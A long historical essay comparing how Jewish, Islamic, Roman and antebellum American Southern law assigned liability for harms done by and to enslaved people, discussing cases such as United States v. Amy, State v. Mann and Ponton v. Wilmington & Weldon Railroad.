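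The Pharisees replied that oxen and donkeys "have no understanding", whereas slaves do (translation from COJS's *Mishnah Yadayim 4:6-8*). They argued that if an owner made his slave angry, the slave might burn someone else's grain, and the owner would have to pay. The rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud later said that such a slave could cost his master a hundred *maneh*, or ten thousand silver coins, a day.

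Both sides assumed that slaves could understand rules. The Sadducees thought this made the owner more responsible, because he could teach his slaves how to behave. The Pharisees thought it made the owner's liability dangerous, because a slave, unlike an ox, could know that his master would pay for any damage and cause some on purpose to hurt him.

The Pharisees had a point about incentives, but it does not justify the whole exemption. It applies only to deliberate damage, and they exempted the owner for accidents too. It also assumes that an angry slave would care more about ruining his master than about how his master would punish him. The Roman option of surrendering the slave would have removed much of the danger, since an innocent master whose slave burned a field could lose no more than the slave's price. The Sadducees may have had a reply, but the surviving account comes from the Pharisees'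 successors and ends with the Pharisees' argument.

The slave was still responsible despite the exemption. Another passage of the Mishnah, Bava Kamma 8:4, says it is bad to collide with a slave or a married woman, because anyone who injures them must pay, but they do not pay if they injure someone else. They must pay later if the slave is freed or the woman is divorced. Until then, they have no property of their own to pay with. Jewish Virtual Library's *Jewish Concepts* lists the lack of wages as one of the differences between a slave and a hired worker. The slave's victim had a claim, but it was worthless unless the owner freed the slave and the slave then earned money.

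The rabbis did not treat a wrong as the act of the person who ordered it, either. In Posen Library's translation of *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, if someone starts a fire through a legally competent person, "the legally competent person is liable". In the Babylonian Talmud, the rabbis reasoned that a man who told a slave to steal for him would not be liable, because the slave was liable himself and merely had nothing to pay with yet. This rule protected even an owner who was to blame, whereas a Roman master who gave such an order would have paid in full.

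### Islamic law: selling the trader to pay his creditors

Muslim jurists treated slaves as property too. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Barda and Barda-Dāri* notes that an owner could sell a slave, give him away or rent him out. A judge could force a sale if the owner did not maintain the slave or injured him badly. An owner could also license a slave to trade, and jurists called such a slave *ma'dhun*, "permitted".

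The Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, goes back to Abu Hanifa, who taught in Iraq in the eighth century. Its jurists gave wide powers to a slave whose master had licensed him to trade. A licence for one kind of trade covered all kinds, though an instruction to buy one particular thing was not a licence. The slave could buy, sell, take and give security, and admit debts. He could not marry, free his own slaves or give presents other than small gifts of food. Because the licence covered every kind of trade, people who dealt with him had less to check than a merchant dealing with a Roman ship's captain. A master could cancel the licence, but the cancellation took effect only once people in the market knew about it.

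If the business failed, the creditors could have the slave himself sold unless the master paid the debts. For example, a slave worth 2,000 dirhams might hold stock worth 3,000 and owe 6,000 to one creditor and 4,000 to another. Selling the slave and the stock would bring in 5,000, half of what he owed, so the creditors would receive 3,000 and 2,000. They could claim the rest from the slave only if he later went free.

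A Roman creditor claiming on the *peculium* could not have had the slave sold, and would have received only what was left of the 3,000 of stock after the master's deductions. Under Hanafi law, a master who sold goods to his indebted slave and handed them over before being paid lost his claim to the price. Abu Hanifa went further and held that once the debts exceeded the combined value of the stock and the slave, the master no longer owned the goods in the slave's hands. His two best-known pupils, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, disagreed.

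Jurists had disagreed from early on about whether an indebted slave could be sold. *Musannaf Ibn Abi Shaybah*, a ninth-century collection, records their opinions. Hasan and Sha'bi let the creditors choose between selling the slave and making him work off the debt. Hakam allowed a sale only when the debt was as large as the slave's value. In one report, Ibrahim allowed the master to sell the slave and capped the master's loss at the price. In another, he forbade any sale, even for a debt of a hundred thousand.

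The later schools also disagreed about who should pay a slave's debts. Ibn Qudama, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1223, reported that Malik and al-Shafi'i, after whom two other schools are named, wanted creditors to be paid from whatever the slave held. If this was not enough, the creditors had to wait until he was free and had money. Ibn Qudama's own school had two traditions, one of which made the master responsible for the debts.

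In the Shi'i reports in Thaqalayn's *A Slave Does Business Who Becomes Indebted*, liability depends more on what the master had allowed. The imam Muhammad al-Baqir said that a master owed the debt if he had allowed the slave to borrow. If he had allowed only trading, he owed nothing, and the slave had to work the debt off. In another report, a man asks the next imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, about an insolvent slave who is worth less than his debts. The imam says the man will owe the debt if he sells the slave but not if he frees him, so the man frees him. A Hanafi master who did the same would have owed the creditors the slave's value.

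Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a modern scholar of Islamic finance, asks in *Limited Financial Liability and the Islamic Viewpoint* whether Islamic law can accept limited liability for shareholders, and uses the licensed slave as a precedent for the limited company. The Hanafi version is a closer match than the Roman *peculium*. A master could license the business, know all about it and take the profits, and still lose only the stock and the slave. Outside creditors also came before him, as they do before shareholders. But while a failed company's unpaid debts normally end with the company, the slave's debts stayed with him, so after he was freed he could still be paying for the failure of a business whose profits had gone to his master.

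### Islamic law: injuries and killings

The Islamic rules on injuries are close to the Roman ones. Malik describes the practice of eighth-century Medina in *Wills and Testaments*, a book of his collection of traditions and rulings. A master could pay for what his slave had stolen, ruined or injured and keep the slave, or he could surrender the slave and owe nothing more. His liability never exceeded the slave's price.

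Malik limited the master's liability to the slave's value even when the master could not surrender the slave. A master was not allowed to part with a slave who had borne him a child, so if she injured someone, he paid for the injury or paid her value, whichever was less. Malik reasoned in *The Mudabbar* that by paying her price the master had in effect surrendered her.

Hanafi law gave masters the same choice between surrender and payment, but it differed from Roman law on multiple victims and on sale. If a slave had injured two people, they shared him in proportion to their claims, whereas in Rome the first to win in court took him. A Roman claim followed the slave to the buyer, but a Hanafi master who knew about the injury and then sold or freed the slave had to pay the full compensation himself. This rule made buyers safer and prevented masters from avoiding a large claim by selling the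 slave quickly. A master who freed the slave without knowing about the injury owed the compensation or the slave's value, whichever was less.

The limit mattered most in accidental killings. When a free man killed someone by accident, Hanafi law required a group that shared responsibility for him, such as the soldiers on the same pay register, to compensate the victim's family with a hundred camels, a thousand gold dinars or ten thousand silver dirhams. When the killer was a slave, his master could hand him over to the family instead. If the slave was worth 1,000 dirhams, the family received 9,000 dirhams less than if the killer had been free.

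If a slave killed someone deliberately, however, the victim's heirs could demand his life, as they could a free killer's, or settle for money. A slave's own confession was enough to convict him, even though executing him destroyed his master's property. A master was not executed for killing his own slave.

### The same fire under each rule

Suppose a slave worth 2,000 coins burns a neighbour's grain. The table compares a small fire with a large one, leaving out penalties and legal costs.

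| Rule | Owner's loss if the grain was worth 500 | Owner's loss if it was worth 10,000 | Neighbour's uncompensated loss in the large fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, owner knew nothing | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Rome, owner could have stopped it | 500 | 10,000 | None |
| Sadducees | 500 | 10,000 | None |
| Pharisees | Nothing | Nothing | 10,000, unless the slave goes free and can pay |
| Malik | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

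This neighbour does best under the Sadducees' rule, and the owner does best under the Pharisees'. Under Roman law and Malik's rule, the neighbour recovers all of his loss from a small fire but only part of it from a large one. The owner can lose no more than the price of the slave, which limits his reason to supervise. He would risk less by giving dangerous work to his cheapest slaves, even though they could do just as much damage.

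The Pharisees could object that the table assumes a fire whatever the rule. If making owners pay led angry slaves to start more fires, the Sadducees' rule could leave neighbours worse off overall. Neither side in the Mishnah mentions a real fire, so we cannot tell how common such revenge was. The objection is weaker against the Roman rule, which limited how much an innocent master could lose. But a slave who hated his master might have welcomed a new owner, and could perhaps have got one by committing a crime.

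Surrender also made the slave bear the consequences of the harm, since he now had to serve the person he had wronged. Under Justinian's *Institutes*, the magistrate would free him if he earned enough to cover the damage, even if the new owner objected.

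## Crime and punishment of slaves in the American South

A Roman master could settle a slave's theft by handing the slave over to the victim. In the American South, courts tried slaves and had them whipped, imprisoned, hanged or sold abroad. Civil law separately determined whether the owner also owed the victim anything. A whipping cost the owner little, but imprisonment or execution took away a worker he had paid for, so he might hire a lawyer to prevent it.

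### Amy and the stolen letter

Amy, whose case raised the problem of fining someone who could own nothing, belonged to Samuel W. Hairston of Patrick County, Virginia. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing a letter containing valuables from the post office at Union Furnace. An 1825 act of Congress set a prison term of two to ten years for "any person" who stole a letter from the mail. At trial, her lawyer argued that a slave was not a person under the act. Judge Halyburton thought the question too new and important to settle before the arrival of Chief Justice Taney, since Supreme Court justices then also sat on regional courts. He let the trial continue, and the jury convicted her. In 1859 the two judges heard argument on whether she should have a new trial. *United States v. Amy* (Circuit Court, D. Virginia) includes the lawyers' speeches as well as the ruling.

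John Howard, who appeared for Hairston, did not dispute that Amy had taken the letter, but argued that Congress could not have meant to include slaves because the penalties made no sense for them. The same act set fines of up to $2,000 for other postal offences. A slave had no money to pay a fine and, Howard said, no liberty to lose in prison. He also took the constitutional right to a jury trial to mean a jury of one's equals, so Amy would need a jury of twelve slaves, which he expected the judges to find absurd.

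Howard also denied that Congress had any power to punish slaves, and he quoted Taney's own opinion in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* from two years earlier. Taney had written that the federal government could deal with slaves only to protect their owners' rights. He had also held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens.

The district attorney, John M. Gregory, told the judges that looking at Amy was the best proof that she was a person. Howard replied that she was obviously a human being, or "natural person", but that a legal person must have rights. He argued that intellect, feeling and will only made a slave "so valuable a chattel", and that lawmakers also ordered certain dangerous animals killed without giving them any rights or duties. The comparison does not fit Amy's case well, because a thief has to intend to take what belongs to someone else, and no prosecutor would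 have tried to prove that intent in a dog.

Taney refused a new trial. He observed that the Constitution described slaves as persons in its clauses on the import of slaves, the return of fugitives and seats in Congress (the three-fifths bargain that Madison had defended). He concluded that judges should read "person" in an act of Congress as including slaves, unless the act's purpose or wording clearly excluded them. Without mentioning *Dred Scott*, he wrote that a slave "is a person, and also property", and as a person had to obey the law.

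Taney also argued, on practical grounds, that if the act did not cover slaves, a criminal could train a slave to rob the mail, and the slave could not testify against him. Convicting Amy did not solve this problem, because she still could not testify against anyone who had put her up to the theft. Her conviction only gave slaves a reason to refuse, and Taney did not ask whether a slave could safely refuse a master who ordered a theft. The Roman jurists Celsus and Julian had disagreed on that question.

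Howard's point about fines was harder to answer. Taney admitted that Congress could not have had slaves in mind when it set the fines. On that reading, "person" included slaves in one part of the act and perhaps not in another. He gave no firm opinion on this, because the only penalty for stealing a letter was prison, and he thought slaves feared prison as much as free people did.

### Persons for crimes, things for everything else

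In *Creswell's Executor v. Walker* (1861), Judge Walker of Alabama tried to state exactly where the line ran between slaves as persons and slaves as property. A slaveholder named Creswell had left a will telling his executor to take his slaves to a free state or to Liberia, "as the said slaves may prefer". Walker held that this gift of freedom was void because it depended on a choice, and slaves had no legal capacity to choose. The objection would not have arisen if Creswell had named only Liberia.

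Courts in six other Southern states had upheld wills that let slaves choose between freedom and slavery. Walker gave those decisions little weight because only the judges in one Georgia case had directly considered whether a slave could make such a choice. He preferred a recent Virginia decision, in which the judges had examined the question at length and reached the same conclusion he did.

Walker also had to answer Thomas Cobb, who wrote a treatise on the law of slavery. Cobb had objected to an earlier Alabama ruling, arguing that judges could not treat a slave as having no will and also hold him responsible for crimes. Walker replied that slaves were rational human beings, so they could commit crimes and were persons for that purpose. But for civil acts, such as making a contract or accepting a legacy, they were "things, not persons". Like the Virginia lawyer of 1858, he treated bargains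 that a slave made for the master as the master's own acts.

Walker's distinction was clear, but it did not answer Cobb. A slave who could decide to burn down a house could also choose between Ohio and Liberia. Walker accepted that slaves had "intellect, conscience, and will" and explained that public policy gave legal effect to their decision to commit a crime but not to their choice of where to go. The incapacity was therefore based on what owners and heirs stood to lose, not on what slaves were able to do. Historians still dispute whether such a rule was contradictory or merely unjust.

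Criminal law counted slaves as persons but did not treat them the same as other defendants. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Schafer 1986) found that in Louisiana more of a slave's actions were crimes and the punishments were often more severe. Alabama gave slaves a jury trial for anything more serious than petty theft, whereas Virginia gave them none. Higginbotham and Jacobs describe the Virginia case of Tyree, who was on trial as a free Black man in 1821 when the court faced the question of whether he was a slave. He would go to the penitentiary if he was free but might hang if he was a slave. Judge Brockenbrough held that a court could hear evidence that such a defendant was a slave only if the defendant himself had raised the objection in time.

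### Who paid for the hanged slave?

Finally, Howard argued on behalf of Amy's owner, Hairston, that the 1825 act conflicted with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Prison could deprive Hairston of Amy's labour for up to ten years, and the act offered him nothing in return. Howard also complained that no official had a duty to send her back from the Washington penitentiary, where people might help her escape to the North. The sentence that Hairston feared might therefore have given Amy a chance of freedom. Howard said that Virginia should whip her instead and send her "about her business", and that Hairston would not object.

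Taney replied that the amendment applied when the government used a slave as property. If the army took a slave to drive wagons in wartime, it had to pay the owner. But a court that punished a slave, he said, was protecting the public from a person who had broken the law, and the owner's loss was an incidental risk of owning this kind of property. Howard had already objected that it mattered little to an owner whether his slave worked for the government as a labourer or as a convict. Taney's distinction depended on the government's purpose, which did not affect the size of the loss. He left open whether Congress ought to pay as a matter of justice.

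States could decide for themselves whether to compensate the owners of executed slaves, because the Fifth Amendment then bound only the federal government. Virginia had paid owners since 1705, and eight of the other twelve colonies also did, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *White Enslavers Receive Money for Execution of Enslaved Black People*. On one day in January 1771, North Carolina's assembly approved nearly £1,000 for the owners of thirteen executed people. A tribunal of slaveholders had set the value of each person, and by the late 1700s the limit was £80. Between 1734 and 1786, North Carolina executed 86 enslaved people in cases that involved compensation.

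Higginbotham and Jacobs report that the historian Ulrich Phillips counted 1,418 condemned slaves in Virginia's surviving payment vouchers, the earliest from 1774. Of these, 346 had been convicted of murder, 257 of burglary and 90 of arson. Many did not hang, because Virginia later began to sell condemned slaves out of the country. Schwarz counted only 454 executions between 1801 and 1865.

The payments to owners varied with the enslaved person's market value. Around 1800, courts in Henrico County and Richmond valued a man named Watt at £45 and another named Lewis at £110, according to the Library of Virginia's *Valuation of Slaves Sentenced to Death*. In 1823 Virginia executed a woman named Hannah for trying to poison a family in Fairfax County. Her owner, the Supreme Court justice Bushrod Washington, received only $50, perhaps because she was old. Most payments were between $350 and $500.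 Another owner received $1,325 for a man who hanged himself before his execution.

In *Acquainted with the Value of Slaves*, Curtis describes a Kentucky case from the Civil War. In April 1863 a jury in Hickman County convicted three runaway slaves, John, James and Elijah, of burning down William Poore's house. The commander of a Missouri regiment had appeared on their behalf. The jury asked the governor to change their death sentences to life in prison, but twenty-five residents petitioned for execution, and he sided with the residents. The court consulted two doctors and a farmer, who valued John at $1,060, James at $1,140 and Elijah at $800, and the state treasury paid these sums to the men's two owners. The statute that provided for these payments included no compensation for Poore.

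James and Elijah's owner had no financial reason to plead for their lives. If the governor had spared them, Kentucky would have paid their owner as if they had been hanged, or he could have taken the proceeds of their prison labour. In another case, two enslaved men named Jordan and Abner were serving life sentences for manslaughter in 1862, when Kentucky's legislators let the governor pardon them if they agreed to return to slavery. Both agreed, and the state sold them at auction outside a courthouse and kept the money.

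### What compensation did to owners' incentives

Legislators disagreed about how much to pay owners. Howard told the Circuit Court, D. Virginia, that some states paid only half or two thirds of a slave's value, and others nothing, so that owners would try harder to keep their slaves from crime. But he said owners in those states often rushed an accused slave across the border and sold him before the sheriff came. Virginia and Maryland paid in full to prevent this.

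Suppose a slave worth $1,000 has committed a capital crime, and a trader from another state offers $800 for a quick sale.

| What the state pays | Owner's loss if the slave hangs | Owner's loss if he sells the slave first |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | Nothing | $200 |
| Two thirds | $333 | $200 |
| Half | $500 | $200 |
| Nothing | $1,000 | $200 |

If the state pays less for an executed slave than a trader would pay for him alive, the owner does better by selling him. The buyer then has a dangerous slave and probably does not know it. Full compensation removes the incentive to sell, but it also removes the owner's financial reason to prevent the crime or pay for a good defence. North Carolina's £80 limit fully compensated the owner of an executed man worth £60, but left the owner of one worth £120 with a £40 loss.

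North Carolina's legislators repeatedly considered compensating the owners of executed slaves. A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Session of November 1792-January 1793* would have done so, but it failed. Sixty years later, the North Carolina General Assembly's *A bill to compensate the owners of slaves who may be executed* proposed that the trial jury value the slave and the owner receive two thirds of that value. Schafer found that Louisiana owners of convicted slaves usually lost when they sought reimbursement in the state supreme court.

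Where the state did compensate owners, taxpayers who owned no slaves helped cover the cost. A Roman victim usually received either money or the slave, but in Virginia and Kentucky public money went to the owner, and the victim had only the satisfaction of seeing the slave punished.

### Witnesses whom the courts would not hear

Taney's worry about the unseen instigator arose from a rule that slaveholders themselves had made. In 1705 Virginia's legislators barred all Black people, slave or free, from testifying in any case. Prosecutors soon needed some of them as witnesses, so in 1723 the legislators let them testify against slaves on trial for their lives, if independent circumstances supported their testimony. In an act of 1732, the legislators called Black witnesses unreliable because of their "base and corrupt natures", but kept this exception. Courts could therefore hang a slave partly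 on testimony they would not accept as proof of a white man's debt. A non-Christian witness who lied could receive thirty-nine lashes and have both ears nailed to the pillory and cut off.

Other states had similar rules. An act of 1805 allowed slaves to testify only for or against other slaves in criminal cases. Toulmin's *A Digest of the Laws of the State of Alabama* reprinted it as law in 1823.

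Enslaved women had almost no protection as a result. Finkelman (2012), in *Slavery in the United States*, points out that the bar ruled out any prosecution of a white man for raping a slave, and any claim that he was the father of her child. Higginbotham and Jacobs found no reported prosecution of a white man for sexually assaulting a Black woman in Virginia before the Civil War.

The rule also harmed white people. In 1806 someone fatally poisoned George Wythe, a signer of the Declaration of Independence and a mentor of Thomas Jefferson. Michael Brown, one of Wythe's freed servants, also died. The suspect was Wythe's grandnephew, George Wythe Sweeney, who had gambling debts, had forged six cheques in Wythe's name and stood to inherit. Investigators found arsenic in the jail where Sweeney had been held. The jury acquitted him, mainly because the most damaging evidence came from Black witnesses,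 whom the court could not hear.

Everyday cases failed for the same reason. When poor white men gambled with slaves, prosecutors often had no competent witness and could not convict them. A planter whose white neighbour stole his corn at night had the same problem if only his slaves had seen the theft. The rule protected white people as a group, but also any white criminal who made sure no other white person was watching.

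Delaware, where most Black people were free, dealt with part of the problem in 1799 by letting free Black people testify in criminal cases if no competent white witness had been present. In 1840 three white men stood trial there for kidnapping William Clarkson, a free Black boy. Their lawyer argued that Clarkson could not testify, because a white accomplice had been present and was able to give evidence. The judge rejected this argument, which would have allowed a kidnapper to keep his victim from testifying by bringing a white accomplice.

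### Lydia and the limits of protection

The testimony rules kept many assaults on slaves out of court, but one North Carolina case reached a jury. Elizabeth Jones had hired out her slave Lydia to John Mann for a year. While Mann was punishing Lydia for a small offence, she ran. He called on her to stop, and when she did not, he shot and wounded her. The Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State v. Mann* (1829) records that the trial judge, Joseph Daniel, told the jury Mann was guilty if the punishment was cruel and out of proportion to the offence. Daniel's reason was that a man who hires a slave has only a limited property right in her. The jury convicted Mann of battery.

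Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction. He accepted an earlier North Carolina decision that a stranger could be prosecuted for beating a slave, but held that an owner could not be prosecuted unless a statute forbade what he had done. A person who hired a slave had the owner's powers during the hire. Lawyers had compared masters to parents and to the teachers of apprentices, who may use only moderate force. Ruffin answered that a parent prepares a child for freedom, while a slave works for someone else's profit and will do so only if he cannot appeal against his master. "The power of the master must be absolute", he wrote, though he admitted that everyone must reject this as a matter of morality.

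Ruffin expected other things to restrain masters, including a few statutes, the disapproval of neighbours and above all the owner's interest in keeping a valuable slave healthy. That interest is much weaker for a hirer, who returns the slave at the end of the year, and Daniel had based his instruction on this difference. Ruffin replied that a hirer needs the same obedience as an owner. ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, notes that earlier Virginia judges had refused to interfere between owners and their slaves, and that Ruffin extended this refusal to Mann, a poor man whom slaveholders would not have thought worthy of such power.

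Some Southern courts and legislatures gave slaves more protection. In 1821, Mississippi judges held that a white person could be indicted for murdering a slave, reasoning that people whom society had deprived of many rights had not necessarily lost them all (quoted in Tushnet 2024, *The American Law of Slavery, 1810-1860*). North Carolina's legislature had made the malicious killing of a slave a crime in 1774, although the penalty for a first offence was only a year in prison. Walker, in Alabama, listed statutes that punished masters for cruelty or for failing to feed their slaves. But a prosecutor still needed a white witness, and most masters could avoid one by choosing when and where to use the whip.

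Ruffin described a slave as someone with "no will of his own", but the judges who tried slaves for theft and murder assumed they had one. Higginbotham and Jacobs note that in 1855 a Missouri court held that an enslaved woman named Celia had no right to kill her master in resisting his sexual assaults. The court treated her as a person who could commit murder but did not let her plead self-defence as a free woman might. Lydia had no claim of her own against Mann either, but under Ruffin's ruling Elizabeth Jones could still sue him if the gunshot had permanently lowered Lydia's value.

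## Hired slaves, trading slaves and injured third parties in the American South

For four or five years a Virginian named Gore sent raw hides to Buzzard's tannery and received leather back, all through his slaves. He never wrote an order or discussed the work with Buzzard. He told the slaves what he wanted, and they passed it on. After Buzzard died, Gore asked for an account of what he owed and objected only to the interest. In court, he argued that the slaves were not his agents, because he had not authorised them in the way a statute on trading with slaves required.

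In 1833 Virginia's highest court rejected this argument. As Higginbotham and Kopytoff explain, the statute required only the owner's "leave or consent", which did not have to be in writing. Gore's dealings with Buzzard and two other tanners showed that he had consented. Ordinary agency law treated the orders as Gore's own, so Buzzard's estate did not need the special remedies that Roman praetors had devised. The slaves who delivered the orders could not have made enforceable contracts for themselves.

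Owners also relied on slaves' judgment when lives were at risk. Randolph, who owned coal pits in Virginia, had hired a slave from Hill. One evening foul air drove the miners out of a pit. The next morning the overseer sent down one of Randolph's own slaves, an experienced foreman, to test the air with a lamp. The overseer said he trusted this man's report as much as his own inspection. The foreman reported that the pit was safe, but the air made the miners ill when they returned, and Hill's slave collapsed into shallow water and drowned. A jury made Randolph pay Hill for the slave's death. In 1836 the appeal judges divided equally, so the verdict stood.

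Higginbotham and Kopytoff point out that neither side questioned the foreman's competence. Finkelman, in *Northern Labor Law and Southern Slave Law*, reads the case differently. Hill's lawyer had argued that a mine owner should not trust an ignorant Black man with such a test, and one judge, Dabney Carr, stressed that only a slave had made it. Another judge, William Brockenbrough, gave a better reason for upholding the verdict. He thought the jury could have found one test with one lamp inadequate in a pit seventy feet deep, however trustworthy the person who made it.

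### Trading bans and slaves who hired themselves out

Gore had tried to avoid paying a debt by using a law that protected owners. From 1705 Virginia punished people who traded with slaves without the owner's consent, and it was still passing acts on the subject in 1841. French Louisiana had stricter rules under the Code Noir, a royal edict on slavery in force there from 1724 to 1803, according to BlackPast's *Black Code of Louisiana*. Under the provisions translated in Palmer's *The Code Noir of 1724* (2019), a slave could not sell even vegetables or firewood without the master's written permission or known mark, and two inspectors in each market were to check these papers. If a slave sold such goods without permission, the master could take them back without refunding the buyer, who also owed him a fine of six livres. For clothes and general merchandise the fine was 1,500 livres, and the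 buyer faced prosecution as a thief.

Lawmakers also tried to stop self-hire, in which a slave found his own employer and usually paid his owner a regular sum from his wages. Virginia passed acts against it in 1782, 1801 and 1808, which suggests the earlier ones had not worked.

Owners probably broke these bans because self-hire was profitable. They received an income without having to find or supervise the slave's work, and they saved the cost of food if the slave bought his own. The Code Noir forbade masters to give slaves a day to work for themselves as a substitute for feeding them. Owners also risked little on the slave's bargains, since Virginia's judges did not enforce contracts that slaves made for themselves.

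Slaves also had a reason to want such arrangements, since they might save enough to buy their freedom. In 1788 a Virginian woman named Rose paid her owner, Rice Parker, £50 for herself. She later paid him £25 for her daughters Judy and Katy, and paid another owner £50 for her son David. Legally, the money she gave Parker for herself already belonged to him, but the legislature passed an act in 1792 freeing all four.

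John Rose, another Virginian, was less fortunate. He had repaid his purchase price to Duncan Rose. Duncan told people that John was free and paid him wages, but died without signing a deed. The administrator of the estate did not oppose John's claim to freedom and only wanted to know whether a court would recognise it, but the court refused. An owner could keep a bargain with a slave for years, but the slave had no claim if the owner died before completing it.

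Palmer, in *The Strange Science of Codifying Slavery*, asks how Louisiana's lawmakers could explain a slave's buying his freedom with money he could not own. Under the state's civil code of 1825, excerpted in *State Laws Govern Slavery, 1824*, a slave could make no contract except one for his own emancipation, and he could hold a *peculium* if his master allowed it. The code also bound masters to deals that slaves made in any business entrusted to them. For unauthorised deals, a master owed only what he had gained. These rules resemble the Roman remedies for appointed managers and for the master's gain, but the code's article on slaves' dealings gave creditors no claim on the *peculium*.

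### Who bore the loss when a hired slave was hurt

Owners also hired out slaves, often to railways, mines and steamboats. The hirer controlled the slave's work, while the owner stood to lose the slave's value. In 1806 Virginia's judges held that the hirer of a slave who had died five months into a year's hire owed nothing for the remaining seven months, because the owner would have suffered the same loss if he had kept the slave at home. If the slave had fallen ill or run away, the hirer would have had to keep paying.

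The parties could change these rules by contract. For example, Skipwith hired out his slave Jefferson to Harvey, a railway contractor, on condition that Jefferson would not work with explosives. Harvey used him in blasting anyway, and an explosion blinded Jefferson. Harvey said the overseer had told Jefferson to stand back, and that Jefferson had come up again unseen. In 1863 the Virginia judges held Harvey liable for breaking the contract, and said he would be liable even if Jefferson's carelessness or disobedience had caused the injury.

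Without such a term, the outcome could depend on whether judges thought a slave could look after himself. Finkelman describes a boy of ten or eleven whose owner hired him to a gold mine in North Carolina. One winter night in 1850 the boy had to drive a horse from nine until morning, without an overcoat. Shortly before dawn, drowsy and in the dark, he fell into the pit and died. The state's judges blamed the boy's carelessness and did not make the hirer pay. They reasoned that a slave does not need the constant watching that an animal or a lifeless object does.

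Three years after the North Carolina judges expected good sense from a drowsy child, the Supreme Court of Georgia took the opposite view of a slave named London. The captain of a steamboat had ordered the slaves to stay on board, but London went into the river to cut away a log. The captain watched him for about half an hour without objecting. The log began to give way, and the current carried London off and drowned him. Judge Joseph Henry Lumpkin held the hirer liable. He wrote that slaves were "incapable of self-preservation", so a hirer had to keep them from danger, in chains if necessary.

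### The fellow-servant rule: Ned and the brakeman

An employer normally had to pay when an employee's carelessness injured someone. In 1837 English judges made an exception, known as the fellow-servant rule, for cases where the victim was a co-worker. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts adopted it in 1842 in the case of Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver whose hand was crushed when another employee's failure to set a switch derailed his train. Shaw argued that workers could watch each other, report a careless colleague and leave if the employer did nothing. He added that Farwell's wage of two dollars a day already paid him for the danger. Finkelman objects that Farwell could not have checked the switches without stopping at every one.

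Shaw's argument was even less plausible for slaves. In *Scudder v. Woodbridge* (1846), Lumpkin considered the death of Ned, an enslaved carpenter. Ned's owner, Woodbridge, had hired him out for a voyage from Savannah to St. Mary's on the steamboat *Ivanhoe*. Ned was helping to free the boat when he got caught in its water wheel and drowned. A jury blamed the boat's officers and awarded Woodbridge $500. The boat's owner, Amos Scudder, appealed, arguing that he was not liable to one employee for the carelessness of another.

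Lumpkin was willing to adopt the fellow-servant rule, but only for free white workers. He explained that slaves "dare not interfere with the business of others", could not testify about what they had seen and could not quit. If Ned had refused the captain's order, the captain would have punished him, and a court would have excused the punishment. An owner on shore could not judge the state of the boat or the skill of its crew. Lumpkin also warned that if employers did not have to pay, "the life of no hired slave would be safe". He upheld the award to Woodbridge.

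Kentucky's judges reached the same result in 1856 in the case of Henry, who lost a leg because an engine driver was going too fast while the crew added cars to the train. Judge Crenshaw reasoned that a slave could not reprimand a white colleague and had to stay at his post even when his life was in danger.

In 1858 North Carolina's judges decided a case very like Farwell's. Mungo Ponton had hired out a slave as a brakeman on a freight train. One night someone left a switch in the wrong position, and a passenger train ran into the freight train and crushed the brakeman to death. The jury awarded Ponton the man's full value, but the trial judge ruled that the railway was not liable. Ruffin upheld that ruling in *Mungo T. Ponton v. Wilmington & Weldon R. Road Co*. Ponton's lawyer had argued that a hired slave had "no will of his own", a phrase Ruffin himself had used in Lydia's case, and could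 not leave a dangerous job. Ruffin replied that the difference between slave and free workers might matter if the slave were to receive the money, but Ponton was suing for himself. He added that Ponton could have bargained for protection in the contract of hire.

| What happened to the hired slave | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|
| Fell ill or ran away (Virginia) | Hirer, who still owed the hire |
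| Died without the hirer's fault (Virginia) | Owner, who also lost the remaining hire |
| Suffered injury in work the contract forbade (Virginia) | Hirer, even if the slave was careless |
| Suffered injury or death through a co-worker's carelessness (Georgia, Kentucky) | Hirer |
| Died through a co-worker's carelessness (North Carolina) | Owner, unless the hirer was at fault or the contract said otherwise |

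Ruffin's point about bargaining is partly right. If an enslaved brakeman worth $1,000 has a one in fifty chance each year of dying through a co-worker's carelessness, the expected loss is $20 a year. Under Ruffin's rule the owner can ask for $20 more in hire, and under Lumpkin's the railway can offer $20 less, so the rule matters little to either side if both know the risk. But Lumpkin had explained why an owner usually would not know it. The company chose its switchmen and could dismiss a careless one, while Ponton might never have met them. The brakeman had no part in the bargain under either rule.

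Ruffin also misdescribed the earlier cases. He counted Georgia among the states that agreed with him, and wrote that Southern courts had disregarded or not noticed the difference between slave and free workers, but Lumpkin had based his whole Georgia decision on that difference. *Madison & Indianapolis Railroad v. Bacon*, an Indiana case of 1855, had also cited Lumpkin in support of the general rule. Finkelman says that North Carolina was the only slave state to apply the rule to slaves, while Higginbotham and Kopytoff say that the courts of other slave states were divided. Citing Slavery Project's *Ponton v. Wilmington & Weldon R. Road, 1858* lists six cases that cited Ruffin's decision between 1874 and 1899, after slavery had ended.

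### Stolen wood and burnt tobacco

Ponton had chosen to do business with the railway, but many victims had no contract with anyone involved. In *Parham v. Blackwelder* (1848), a case before the Supreme Court of North Carolina, a slave belonging to Elizabeth Blackwelder took her wagon and team onto Amelia Parham's land, cut a load of wood worth fifty cents and hauled it to Blackwelder's yard. The trial judge told the jury that an owner was liable for such an act by a slave, although an employer would not be liable if a free servant had done it.

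The higher court disagreed and ordered a new trial. Its judges held that an owner was liable for a slave's deliberate trespass only if she had ordered or later approved it. Parham could presumably still try to prove that Blackwelder had approved it by keeping the wood.

The trial judge distinguished slaves from free servants because a victim could sue a free servant but not a slave. The higher court answered that most free servants had no money either, and that slaves already faced whipping for some acts for which a free person could not be indicted. The judges also feared that servants who disliked their employers could ruin them. South Carolina's judges had heard a similar argument in 1802, when a lawyer warned that slaves might band together to bankrupt their master. The Pharisees had exempted owners for the same reason.

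Owners were liable for some of the harm their slaves did. In *Campbell v. Staiert* (1818), the Supreme Court of North Carolina said that a master had to pay if his servant, while on the master's business, carelessly drove into a neighbour's carriage, but not if the servant hit it on purpose without the master's knowledge or consent. Higginbotham and Kopytoff found no Virginia decision on slaves' carelessness, but they assume that owners were liable there too, because otherwise few people would have dealt with owners through their slaves.

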